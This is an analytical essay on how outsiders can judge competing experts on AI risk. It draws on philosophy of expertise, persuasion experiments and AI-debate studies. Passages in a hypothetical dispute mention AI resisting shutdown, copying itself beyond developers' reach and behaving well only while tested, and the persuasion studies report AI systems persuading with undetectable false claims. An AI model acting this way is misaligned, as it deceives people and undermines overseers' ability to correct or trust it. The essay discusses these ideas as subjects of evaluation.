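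When people do take advice, they may take it for poor reasons. In *Information Resonance*, Malmendier, Oprea and Veldkamp (2026) found that people follow a stranger's advice much more often if the stranger resembles them. Shared politics, personality traits and even superficial preferences all had this effect. The researchers designed the experiment so that resemblance would be a poor guide to whether the advice was good or relevant. A reader who trusts one AI researcher over another because of a shared sense of humour is probably making this mistake.

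### Explanations that sound scientific

An explanation gives listeners more to judge by than a bare answer, and they can make some use of it. Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed this in a 2008 study that is better known for a more discouraging result. They gave people short explanations of psychological findings. Some were good, and others merely restated the finding. Half of each kind also included a sentence about brain scans that added nothing to the reasoning. The participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts.

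All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. But the irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations much more satisfying to the novices and to the students, even after a term of classes, though it did not fool the experts. Later experiments, some by Weisberg and her colleagues, replicated the effect and found that irrelevant detail from almost any science more fundamental than the one in question can make an explanation more appealing. The separate claim that pictures of brains are persuasive has replicated poorly.

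This finding probably carries over to talks on AI risk. A speaker can show a graph of falling training loss (a measure of a model's prediction errors) and say that AI will therefore escape human control within three years, without giving any of the steps between. Even an accurate graph can have the same effect as the brain scan. A sceptic can also skip steps, by describing how a model predicts the next word and concluding that it could never be dangerous. An insider in machine learning would notice the gap in either argument. Lay listeners might notice it too if they were shown the argument without the technical part.

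### Persuasion by volume

Weisberg's participants read a few sentences and rated them. In real arguments, the persuader can respond to the listener and keep making new points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this kind of persuasion, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the main studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with someone arguing for it, then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The researchers compared the change in participants' ratings with the change in a control group that had chatted about something non-political.

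The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, 87 winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and about 13 for the AI systems.

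The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, still well short of the AI's, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

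Hackenburg and colleagues think this is because the faster AI could fit in more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when it was slowed down. They used an automated system to extract the claims and check them on the web. Across thirteen groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. Thirteen averages are not many, and slowing the AI down also changed other things about the conversation, so the evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker than the evidence that speed and length do.

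More worryingly, listeners couldn't spot errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and left listeners feeling they had learned just as much. Some AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but listeners apparently couldn't tell.

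The study measured whether listeners could tell good evidence from bad, and mostly they couldn't. The proposals were matters of policy with no agreed right answer, so the study can't show whether listeners' opinions moved towards the truth or away from it. The AI's lead over the human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed listeners and 5.4 among better informed ones, so knowing more about the issue helped slightly.

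The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. In a separate study, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a control group, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. That difference had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when the same people received another pound. So one conversation with a fluent stranger probably won't settle anybody's view of AI risk. Listening to the same fluent podcaster every week could have a more lasting effect, but the study didn't test that.

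Only the person being persuaded argued back in these conversations, so they are better evidence about interviews, solo essays and chatbot conversations than about debates. In AI safety, a person who can produce thirty plausible considerations in fifteen minutes will tend to seem more expert than one who offers three good ones and stops to check a reference. Listeners who can't check the thirty considerations should give very little weight to how many there are.

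### Hearing two sides

A single fluent adviser can help or mislead people, depending on whether the advice is right. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every respect. The share choosing the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in the outcome made no difference. Human advisers pushed people in the same directions, but less strongly.

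Many of these people followed bad advice even though they could have found the right answer by comparing the funds themselves. An opposing adviser might have pointed out the difference in a sentence. Debate as a way of supervising AI is based on this idea. Two advisers who know more than the judge argue for opposite answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

The best evidence that debate helps comes from reading-comprehension tests. In a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about short stories they hadn't read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge quotations from it, which the software confirmed were genuine. Other judges heard a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing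 one adviser. More skilful debaters made judges more accurate, while more skilful single advisers made them less accurate.

Akbir Khan and colleagues found something similar in 2024 with AI debaters. Human judges who had not read the story reached 88 per cent accuracy after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they had only the question. These results look far better than those of the economics experiments, although the judges were no more expert in their subject than the students were in theirs. Unlike the students, the judges were given reasons and quotations and saw an opponent challenge both.

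Still, debate doesn't always help. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave judges a limited time to answer the same kind of question, with short written arguments for two possible answers. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, and neither did adding a round of rebuttals. The later experiments may have worked because they had longer exchanges in which debaters could respond to each other, but they differed in other ways too.

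Stories are also an easy case because nobody has a strong opinion about a character in a story they haven't read. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested a harder subject by asking judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to assess factual claims about it. Judges were about ten percentage points more accurate after hearing two AI systems debate a claim than after hearing one system argue for a single side. The gain was larger for judges with mainstream beliefs, but the sceptics also improved. This is encouraging because audiences for debates about AI usually have opinions already.

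The judges' ability to check claims carries over least well to debates about AI strategy. In the reading experiments, one answer was right, the story contained the evidence for it, and a judge could see whether a quotation was real. Published research provides something like this for claims about COVID-19, but for only some claims about AI strategy. If one speaker says that a model sabotaged a test and the other says that the researchers had told it to, somebody can check the paper. If they disagree about whether governments will agree to slow down, no paper can settle the question, and both may be wrong.

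Public debates also rarely match two equally prepared people with equal time. The persuasion study is relevant here too, because a debater who makes ten claims in the time it takes to refute one can leave nine unanswered. An audience might reasonably think less of a speaker who can't answer an important objection, though this leaves open whether winning arguments is a sign of expertise. Listeners probably do best to pick one claim that both speakers agree is important, ask each for the evidence, and ignore the other claims until they have checked it.

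## Which signs of reliability can an outsider check?

A listener who can't judge an expert's claims may still be able to judge the expert. Jurors do this with eyewitnesses, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that novices could use in a similar way when two experts disagree:

- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
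- appraisals by people who can judge experts, including the credentials those people award;
- signs of interests or biases that could distort an expert's view;
- track records, meaning how often each expert's earlier claims turned out to be right.

Goldman doesn't claim that the list is complete. As Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) point out in *Non experts*, he also gives no details of how to combine the five, which becomes a problem when the expert with the better arguments also has more to gain.

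Suppose two researchers, Nadia and Owen, disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control. Nadia thinks it could. She argues that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off, and that a capable enough system could copy itself to computers its developers can't reach. Owen thinks this is very unlikely, because models do what their training has shaped them to do, and developers would find and fix a dangerous one before releasing it. Both have doctorates in machine learning. A civil servant who has to brief a minister has read an essay by each of them and can't tell who is right.

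An outsider can look at the experts' arguments, appraisals of their expertise, and their interests. Track records won't help, because nobody has one with systems more capable than any that exist. Counting experts won't settle the matter either, because specialists are divided.

### Arguments and the people who make them

One of the two ways an argument can help a novice is by giving them what Goldman calls direct justification, which is good reason to accept its premises and to think that they support its conclusion. Someone who comes to agree with Nadia this way isn't deferring to her. Novices rarely have this justification, because many of the premises are esoteric and the experts usually dispute how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. The civil servant can follow the point about the off switch without knowing any machine learning. But the point matters only if training will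 produce systems that pursue goals persistently, and Owen denies that it will.

With indirect justification, the listener treats the argument as evidence about the speaker. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence, while the other offers none. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but can see who is making them. Goldman calls this advantage dialectical superiority. The novice infers that the better performer probably knows more, and then that the expert who knows more is probably right. Both inferences can fail, and someone who has read only a one-line newspaper summary of each view can't make either.

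Suppose Owen says that the models he works with stop when he tells them to. Nadia answers that they are too weak to do anything else. Owen says that developers would notice any change during testing. Nadia answers that a capable system would recognise a test and behave well until it was over. If Owen has no reply, Nadia is ahead by Goldman's standard. But conspiracy theorists always have a reply too, because they can attribute any lack of evidence to the cover-up. Counting unanswered points therefore favours positions that no observation could challenge. Nadia's position avoids this problem if researchers could catch a model that was hiding something, perhaps by examining its internal computations, but the civil servant would have to ask another specialist whether they could.

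Goldman also considers how quickly and smoothly an expert answers. An expert who answers quickly may have met the objection before and thought it through, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give the same impression. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argues that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial courts. Someone who appears on a podcast about AI every week has practised answering the same questions, and will probably sound less hesitant than a researcher who spent those hours in the lab.

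Grundmann doubts that dialectical skill is good evidence of expertise. A quack can raise as many objections and reply as quickly as an expert, and listeners would already need to be experts to tell which objections are good and which replies are correct. He objects similarly to treating the ability to teach a subject as a sign of real expertise, since people have successfully taught astrology, phrenology and alchemy.

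This is persuasive about fluency, but listeners can notice some failures without any expertise. If Nadia asks how Owen would test a system that knew it was being tested, and he replies with the number of tests his company runs, anyone paying attention can see that he hasn't answered. That is a reason to ask him again and, if he never answers, to give less weight to his reassurance about testing. It isn't much of a reason to believe Nadia about everything else.

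### Appraisals by other experts

Goldman calls people who can judge experts meta-experts. Their appraisals include degrees, professional licences and informal recommendations. When examiners award a doctorate, they vouch that the candidate has mastered the methods and knows the facts they consider basic. Goldman therefore treats a credential as a kind of agreement between the candidate and the examiners, and a school of astrology could award diplomas on the same basis.

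His solution is to begin with experts whose success novices can see. A patient who has watched a doctor cure one person after another has reason to trust the doctor's opinion of other doctors, and some reason to trust those the doctor has trained. Ana trusts Carla on Ben's recommendation in a similar way, except that her trust starts from her own knowledge instead of visible results.

The civil servant can confirm that Nadia and Owen have the degrees they claim, and can ask well-known researchers about them. The answers may be quite reliable about who understands how to train models. But nobody has yet kept a system far more capable than people under control, so no appraisal of either researcher's views on control can rest on anyone's demonstrated success at it. She would do better to ask each referee what they have checked than whether Nadia is "good". Grundmann also notes that honours record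 past competence, and gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

### Interests and biases

Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who has no clear reason to mislead people over one who does. Interests can also distort sincere opinions. An expert witness whom defence lawyers hire regularly has a reputation to keep up and may find the defence's case more convincing as a result.

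Goldman's evidence is a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies might mostly pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well, which would be an innocent explanation for part of the gap. Even so, a reader who knows nothing else about a favourable study should be warier if the manufacturer paid for it.

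Suppose Owen works for a company that sells AI, and Nadia works for a charity whose donors are afraid of it. The civil servant can learn this in five minutes from their web pages. It is much harder to tell which of them is more biased as a result. Owen probably earns more, but Nadia might lose her job, her sense of purpose and several friends if she decided the danger was small. They may also have chosen their employers because of opinions they already held.

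A statement against the speaker's interest is more useful. Neel Nanda says that interpretability, his own field, is probably too popular, and professional self-interest is a poor explanation for that view. If Owen admits that his company's tests would miss a model that was hiding its abilities, the civil servant should take that admission more seriously than Owen's general reassurance.

Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares, because asking more of its members won't reveal them. Researchers who compete for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. A field that excludes certain points of view may overlook evidence that people with those views would have noticed. Many of Nadia's colleagues presumably went into AI safety because they were already worried, while many of Owen's joined a company because they weren't. Each group's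 support for its own member is therefore weaker evidence that the member is right.

### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson turned checks like these into practical advice for citizens. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that a democracy can base its policies on research most voters can't assess if they can assess the people who report it and find out where the trustworthy experts agree.

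She ranks people by training and achievement. A doctorate counts for more than a master's degree, active research counts for more than a doctorate alone, and major grants and awards count for more still. She also lists warning signs, which Grundmann summarises as past fraud, misrepresenting other people's arguments, cherry-picking evidence and avoiding peer review. Another is what she calls dialogic irrationality, which includes repeating a claim without answering those who have publicly refuted it.

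Anderson applied her criteria to climate change. She concluded that anyone with an ordinary education and web access could work out whom to believe, partly because people who deny that humans are warming the planet avoid peer review and ignore refutations.

The civil servant could run some of these checks on Nadia and Owen in an afternoon. She could compare Owen's description of the argument about losing control of AI with Nadia's essay. If he says Nadia predicts that AI will hate people, when she wrote only that it might resist shutdown, he has misrepresented her. The civil servant could also look up an experiment Nadia cites, in which a model tried to copy itself, and see whether the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal no matter what. If they had and Nadia left that out, it counts against her reliability.

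Other checks don't transfer well to AI strategy. Much of the writing consists of essays and reports that nobody submits to a journal, so a lack of peer review doesn't distinguish careful writers from careless ones. There is also no consensus on whether AI will escape control, whereas Anderson's example relied heavily on the consensus on climate change.

Grundmann points out that warning signs such as dishonesty are a reason to stop trusting someone, but their absence doesn't show that the person is an expert. If Nadia and Owen both pass every check, the civil servant has learned that they are both honest and careful, but not which of them is right.

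### Does it take an expert to use the checks?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that the checks fail just when people need them. He accepts that Goldman and Anderson chose sensible criteria, that people already use them and that they filter out some bad advice. But disputes tend not to last when a simple check shows which expert is better, and those that do last have articulate people with good credentials on both sides, each accusing the other of bias. For example, those who doubted climate science could point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

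To go further, the novice has to answer questions that themselves take expertise. Tobacco companies, for example, funded a lot of real research, some of it on genuine but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Levy argues that it takes expertise to see why this money was corrupting when government grants were not. Climate sceptics say that scientists also depend on grants and prestige. The usual reply is that anyone who overturned the consensus would become famous. Levy thinks this reply is too quick, because the attempt would take years and require many laboratories to cooperate, which existing pressures would make difficult. He doesn't believe that climate scientists are as compromised as the tobacco industry's allies, but he claims that a novice who is seriously in doubt can't work this out.

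Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts pass judgement in a field outside their competence. A specialist in viral evolution is probably trespassing if they decide, on their own assessment of the evidence, that lockdowns did more good than harm. Levy argues that a novice does much the same thing, with even less training, when they decide which of two experts has been more biased or more independent of their colleagues.

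He thinks that in practice people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university comes to trust its professors, and then what the professors say about vaccines. When Fox News captions a guest with the name of an institution, viewers reasonably assume that the channel has found a proper expert. Readers of the *New York Times* do the same with the people it quotes. Both groups pay attention to credentials, but they reach different conclusions because they started by trusting different institutions, and checking more credentials wouldn't change that.

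This is a serious problem for Anderson. Her climate example works for readers who already think scientific journals are mostly honest. Someone who thinks the journals shut out dissenters can apply the same criteria and reach the opposite conclusion. Anderson thinks people can apply the criteria reliably but that political divisions discourage them from doing so, and she proposes more conversation across party lines. Levy thinks most people already apply them.

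Psychological research partly supports him. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo compare Goldman's list with Hugo Mercier's review of how people assess what others tell them. Even without philosophical advice, people consider a speaker's past performance, access to information and incentives, as well as the arguments and what the majority thinks. If so, reminding them of the list may not add much. But people also depart from these habits systematically, often along social or cultural lines, so their judgments could still improve.

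The philosopher Johnny Brennan (2020) suggests that people should examine how they judge experts, and he is cautiously hopeful about this. One of his examples is William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Brennan considers Happer a trespasser on climate science, but asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy thinks the problem is harder than that, because climate science relies heavily on physics, so being a physicist doesn't show that someone is outside the field. It is even less clear who counts as a trespasser on the question of AI control, which involves computer science, economics and philosophy.

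Brennan's advice would still help the civil servant catch some mistakes. She might notice that she looked up who pays Owen but not who pays Nadia, and she can correct this without knowing anything about AI. The advice wouldn't help if she treated both researchers equally but started with a mistaken distrust of all companies or all charities. Knowing about a bias also doesn't always remove it. In the experiment with the expert and the charlatan, most students chose the charlatan even after the experimenters had explained exactly how it picked its answers.

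Levy seems right about Nadia and Owen, but he takes the argument too far. Comparing a quotation with its source is not trespassing, because it requires only the ability to read and a document that both sides accept as genuine. Levy himself suggests in a footnote that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding one, because the person choosing can build on what the experts agree on. Such checks can rule out many careless and dishonest people, but they can't help an outsider choose between people who are honest and competent, as Nadia and Owen may well be.

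Levy would rather improve the environment in which people decide whom to trust. He compares this with the trade associations and stock exchanges that helped strangers do business once cities had grown too large for people to rely on personal reputation. Similar institutions might make reliable sources easier to find. But whoever decided which AI strategists such an institution should endorse would face the same problem as the civil servant.

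### Cognitive islands

In some domains, outsiders have no reliable basis for deciding whom to trust. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen first describes domains that do offer outsiders a test. Anyone can test a self-proclaimed expert axe-thrower by handing them an axe and pointing at a target. Few people can assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, which is a good reason to trust the field and the licences it grants.

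Nguyen calls a domain subtle if its results offer no test that an ordinary adult could apply. Particle physics is probably subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors produce power, so outsiders can extend their trust from the engineering to the physics. A cognitive island is a subtle domain with no such link to a testable one, where only experts can identify experts. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are probably islands. He calls a domain a cognitive swamp if it has tests and links but they are so obscure that it behaves like an island for a while. High finance before the mortgage crash may have been one.

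Expert advice can still be useful on an island. Nguyen argues that most people who want moral advice already know something about morality, and that people with some expertise can recognise more of it. Nguyen therefore rejects Michael Cholbi's argument that only novices need moral experts and that novices can't identify them. In one of Nguyen's cases, an academic adviser keeps challenging a student's considered views with new arguments. The student usually comes to find the adviser's arguments better, and so has good reason to conclude that the adviser knows more. But an island can't have what Nguyen calls a public license, a way of evaluating experts that all sides accept. Libertarians and progressives may agree on who is an economist and still disagree about which economists to trust.

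A more serious danger is the runaway echo chamber. A person is at risk if they rely on experts to check their views, use their own judgement in the domain to choose those experts, and have no independent way of finding out that this judgement is bad. People with roughly sound judgement will choose good advisers and improve, but those with poor judgement will choose poor advisers, who confirm their mistakes and add to them. One of Nguyen's examples is a racist who looks for moral guidance and picks a more fanatical racist.

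Honest, diligent people can start with slight leanings and become confident of opposite views. Suppose a student thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will escape control. Looking for the best advice she can find, she asks the writer whose essay impressed her most what to read next, and reads everything on the list. A year later, she can answer most objections to her view and knows a dozen intelligent people who share it. Another student begins slightly sceptical, does the same with a sceptical writer, and becomes just as confident of the opposite view.

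Listening to everyone equally may not solve the problem. Nguyen describes computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which people let everybody influence them. These people moved towards the truth only if the more confident among them were also more likely to be right. Otherwise, whichever beliefs were most entrenched spread instead.

### How much of AI strategy is an island?

Nguyen doesn't discuss AI, but his definitions can be applied to it piece by piece. Some strategic questions are connected to domains in which outsiders can check results:

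| Linked domain | What an outsider can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Whether today's systems do what a researcher says they do | How much more capable systems will behave |
| Forecasting | Whether a dated prediction came true | Warnings with no date, and disasters that would leave nobody to check |
| Economics | Sales, prices, wages and how many firms use AI | Whether companies will give up profits to avoid an unprecedented danger |

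The link to economics is weaker than it looks, because Nguyen suspects that macroeconomics may itself be an island. Other questions, such as what a rejected plan would have achieved, have hardly any link to a testable domain. How to weigh a small chance of human extinction against cures for diseases is partly a moral question, so at least that part of AI strategy is probably on an island.

The software link also differs from the one between nuclear engineering and particle physics. A reactor works only if the physics it depends on is about right, so a working reactor is evidence for that physics. A chatbot would work just as well today whether Nadia or Owen was right about future systems, so it is evidence that its makers understand training, but not that their views on control are correct. Stronger evidence would be a safety measure, designed using Nadia's theory, that caught a model doing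 something the theory predicted and Owen had not expected. Even that would leave some doubt about systems far more capable than the one tested.

Experts are also harder to assess when their task is open-ended. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo describe Carlo Martini's comparison of two committees of economists. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee meets regularly to steer inflation towards a target. The US Senate gave the Boskin Commission a single task in 1995, which was to reassess how the country measured inflation. Martini argues that criteria such as objectivity work for assessing the Bank's committee but are hardly adequate for a commission with such an open-ended task. Deciding whether advanced AI will stay under control is much more like the Boskin Commission's task.

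AI strategy as a whole is therefore closer to a swamp than an island. The civil servant can use the testable parts to rule people out. If Owen keeps making mistakes about what current models can do, she should trust him less about future ones. She can also protect herself against a runaway echo chamber by choosing advisers who are accurate on questions she can check, rather than those whose views on catastrophe sound sensible to her. That will improve her beliefs about catastrophe only if people who understand current models also tend to judge catastrophe better. Understanding current models doesn't guarantee good judgment about catastrophe, since Nadia and Owen both understand them and at least one of the two is wrong.

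## Does research skill carry over to strategy?

In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* (2025), Nanda says that people who ask him about strategy after his talks on interpretability take his answers far too seriously. They see that he is good at research and assume he is good at strategy too. He argues that a strong research record is only weak evidence of strategic judgement, because research and strategy need different skills.

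One of the main differences between research and strategy is feedback. A researcher who believes that one part of a network handles French can switch that part off and see whether the model gets worse at French. If she believes that governments will never agree to slow AI down, she could hold that opinion for ten years without learning anything that settles it. Strategists have to extrapolate from past trends and rely on analogies, and Nanda says it can be hard to tell whether your own reasoning is nonsense. He suspects that some researchers do very well with plenty of feedback but form bad opinions without it, and never correct them because the evidence is never strong enough.

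### What strategy needs and research does not select for

Strategy also takes knowledge that nobody needs in order to publish a good interpretability paper. Nanda lists several examples, and says that most researchers, including him, haven't gone through any selection for knowing about them:

- what future AI systems will be able to do, and what their psychology will be like;
- whether a government will start something like a Manhattan Project for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do);
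- how large an "alignment tax" companies and governments will pay, meaning the extra cost of making a system safe;
- which companies are likely to reach AGI first, and whether being first will matter much if several get there in stages;
- how likely loss of control is compared with misuse, accidents and dangers that nobody has thought of.

Some of a researcher's knowledge carries over to strategy. A strategist has to know enough about a technique to notice when their own claims about it are deeply confused, or at least have experts nearby who will tell them. They also need some idea of what the technique will eventually be able to do. Writing efficient code and knowing the latest tricks matter much less. Nanda finds it very useful to spend his working days with people who think about AGI safety, but he warns that people's opinions often reflect whom they talk to most.

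He gives more weight to ground-breaking research, such as Chris Olah's early work on "circuits", the small groups of connected units that carry out a computation inside a neural network. Repeated success is better evidence, since a single success could be luck. But even repeated success shows only that a person can pursue an ambitious research goal. They may still be bad at choosing goals that will matter when AGI arrives.

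For example, researchers could quickly tell whether a particular sparse autoencoder had trained properly, but they took much longer to find out that the whole approach would disappoint them.

When someone offers a view of the big picture, Nanda advises asking what evidence there is that this person is good at strategy in particular. Impressive papers don't establish this. He recommends learning many different people's views well enough to argue each one coherently, which is close to preparing for Caplan's ideological Turing test, and then combining them into an overall picture. He thinks forming one's own views is valuable but somewhat overrated.

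He does think it makes sense to defer to experienced researchers about what people in the field believe. Goldman would call that a secondary question, and a researcher can answer it well while being wrong about the danger itself.

### When experience makes people better

Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists who studied when people can trust an expert's intuition, started from opposite experiences. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. They were generally good at it. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could tell how they would do in combat. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no value, but the feeling didn't go away.

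Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. They treat skilled intuition as a kind of recognition. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but when researchers asked them about specific cases, they found that the nurses were responding to real signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

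This kind of skill requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building that is about to collapse very probably gives some warning, and a commander who has seen many fires can learn to notice it. A share price probably gives none, because if public information could predict the price, traders would already have acted on it. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. A trader who sees the closing price every day gets prompt feedback but may still learn nothing about tomorrow's price.

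People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them and his predictions kept coming true.

The doctor presumably felt sure of himself, and so did Kahneman. Their confidence was weak evidence that they were right, because people can't tell by how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill. Kahneman and Klein say that confidence often depends on how well a person's information fits together, rather than on how good it is. A researcher whose opinions about AI all support one another will tend to sound certain, even if those opinions all rest on the same guess.

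### Shanteau's list

The psychologist James Shanteau had reached similar conclusions earlier. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he tried to explain why some researchers found experts impressive and others found them badly flawed. He thought they had studied different kinds of experts. Cognitive scientists had mostly looked at experts in static domains such as physics, while decision-making researchers had looked at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Competence depends on knowledge and skill, but also on whether the task allows anyone to become good at it.

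His review of the evidence sorted occupations like this:

| Experienced people did well | Experienced people did badly | Good at some tasks, bad at others |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters, and judges of livestock, soil and grain | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

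Experts did better on repetitive, predictable tasks that gave feedback and that they could break into parts and analyse objectively. They did worse when the task was unique, when it involved people's behaviour, and when experts disagreed about what they were looking at. A field with a poor record can improve as people develop better measurements and methods.

Mathematicians are in the first column and intelligence analysts are in the second. A machine learning researcher who predicts whether China and the United States will cooperate on AI safety has moved from work like a mathematician's to work like an intelligence analyst's, often within the same talk.

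Kahneman and Klein think nearly all professionals are good at some parts of their work and bad at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at checking how much customers owe a company and much worse at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed, yet have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. The two questions look almost the same, and it is hard for the analyst or anyone watching to see where the skill stops. Similarly, a researcher may be able to tell whether a safety method works but not whether companies will use it, and that limit may be just as hard to see.

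### Three kinds of work on AI

The two conditions give different answers for different work on AI:

| | Interpretability experiments | AI policy | Forecasts of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do similar causes have similar effects? | Usually | Sometimes | Nobody knows, because there are no past cases |
| How soon does feedback arrive? | Often within days or weeks | After years, mixed up with other causes | Possibly never |
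| How many attempts does one person get? | Hundreds | A few | None |

Interpretability does well on both. A trained network stays the same while people study it, and a researcher can repeat an experiment as often as she likes. But the feedback can mislead her. She might look at the ten sentences that most strongly activate some part of a network, decide that this part represents legal language, and never check the sentences that would prove her wrong. Testing methods on concrete tasks, as Nanda's team now does, makes such mistakes easier to catch.

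Policy experts are skilled at some parts of their work but not others. Someone who has worked in a legislature for ten years has had plenty of feedback on how to get a bill passed, but far less on whether the bills did any good. If a law prevents an AI disaster, people will see the same thing they would have seen if there had never been any danger. So policy experience should make people better at predicting what governments will do than at knowing what they ought to do.

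Forecasts of catastrophe are much worse. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same category as predictions of individual share prices, because the outcomes of both are effectively unpredictable. They ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. If the future of AI is as unpredictable, nobody is good at forecasting it, so research skill can't be evidence that someone is.

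Nanda doesn't go that far, since he thinks people vary a lot in strategic skill. He may be right, because strategy is only partly intuition. A strategist can write out an argument, and other people can check the parts that depend on known facts. Some mistakes are also quite easy to identify, such as planning around a tool nobody has built. But when a researcher says that 20 per cent "feels right" for the chance of human extinction, it's hard to see how they could have had the practice needed to make that feeling reliable.

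### Talent from other fields

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to argue that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, made a related point about technical alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" questioned the hope that money could attract geniuses to it from other fields. He argued that fast feedback makes it easy to see who is brilliant, but that those people may not do equally great work without it. They may also have chosen fields where their talent would be easy to see over those where it was most needed. He conceded that very talented people who had done the reading had a better chance of contributing than a random person.

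The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky. He has spent decades thinking about AI risk, but that isn't the same as practice with results, because he has had little feedback on his central prediction.

Philosophers have a more general account of why success in one field is a poor guide to another. Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) starts with Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When researchers ran studies and found no such effects, he accused the medical establishment of fraud.

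Pauling crossed an obvious boundary. Experts can more easily trespass without noticing when they answer what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. His example is what caused the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" is also a hybridized question. A researcher who answers it from knowledge of neural networks alone is missing evidence, skills or both, and Ballantyne thinks that realising this is a reason to be less confident.

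He considers three ways a trespasser might defend their confidence. They might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most people would say of astrology. They might say that evidence from their own field settles the matter, though it would then be odd that informed people were still arguing. Or they might say that their skills transfer, which is probably the most tempting defence for AI researchers, since they are often very good at reasoning and are aware of it.

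Skills do sometimes transfer. In a 1941 experiment in Cincinnati, boys fired BB guns at a target under water. Light bends at the surface, so the target wasn't where it seemed to be. When the experimenters changed the depth, the boys who had first learned how this works needed fewer shots to adjust. But the new task was almost the same as the old one. Psychologists are much more pessimistic about transfer between tasks that have little in common.

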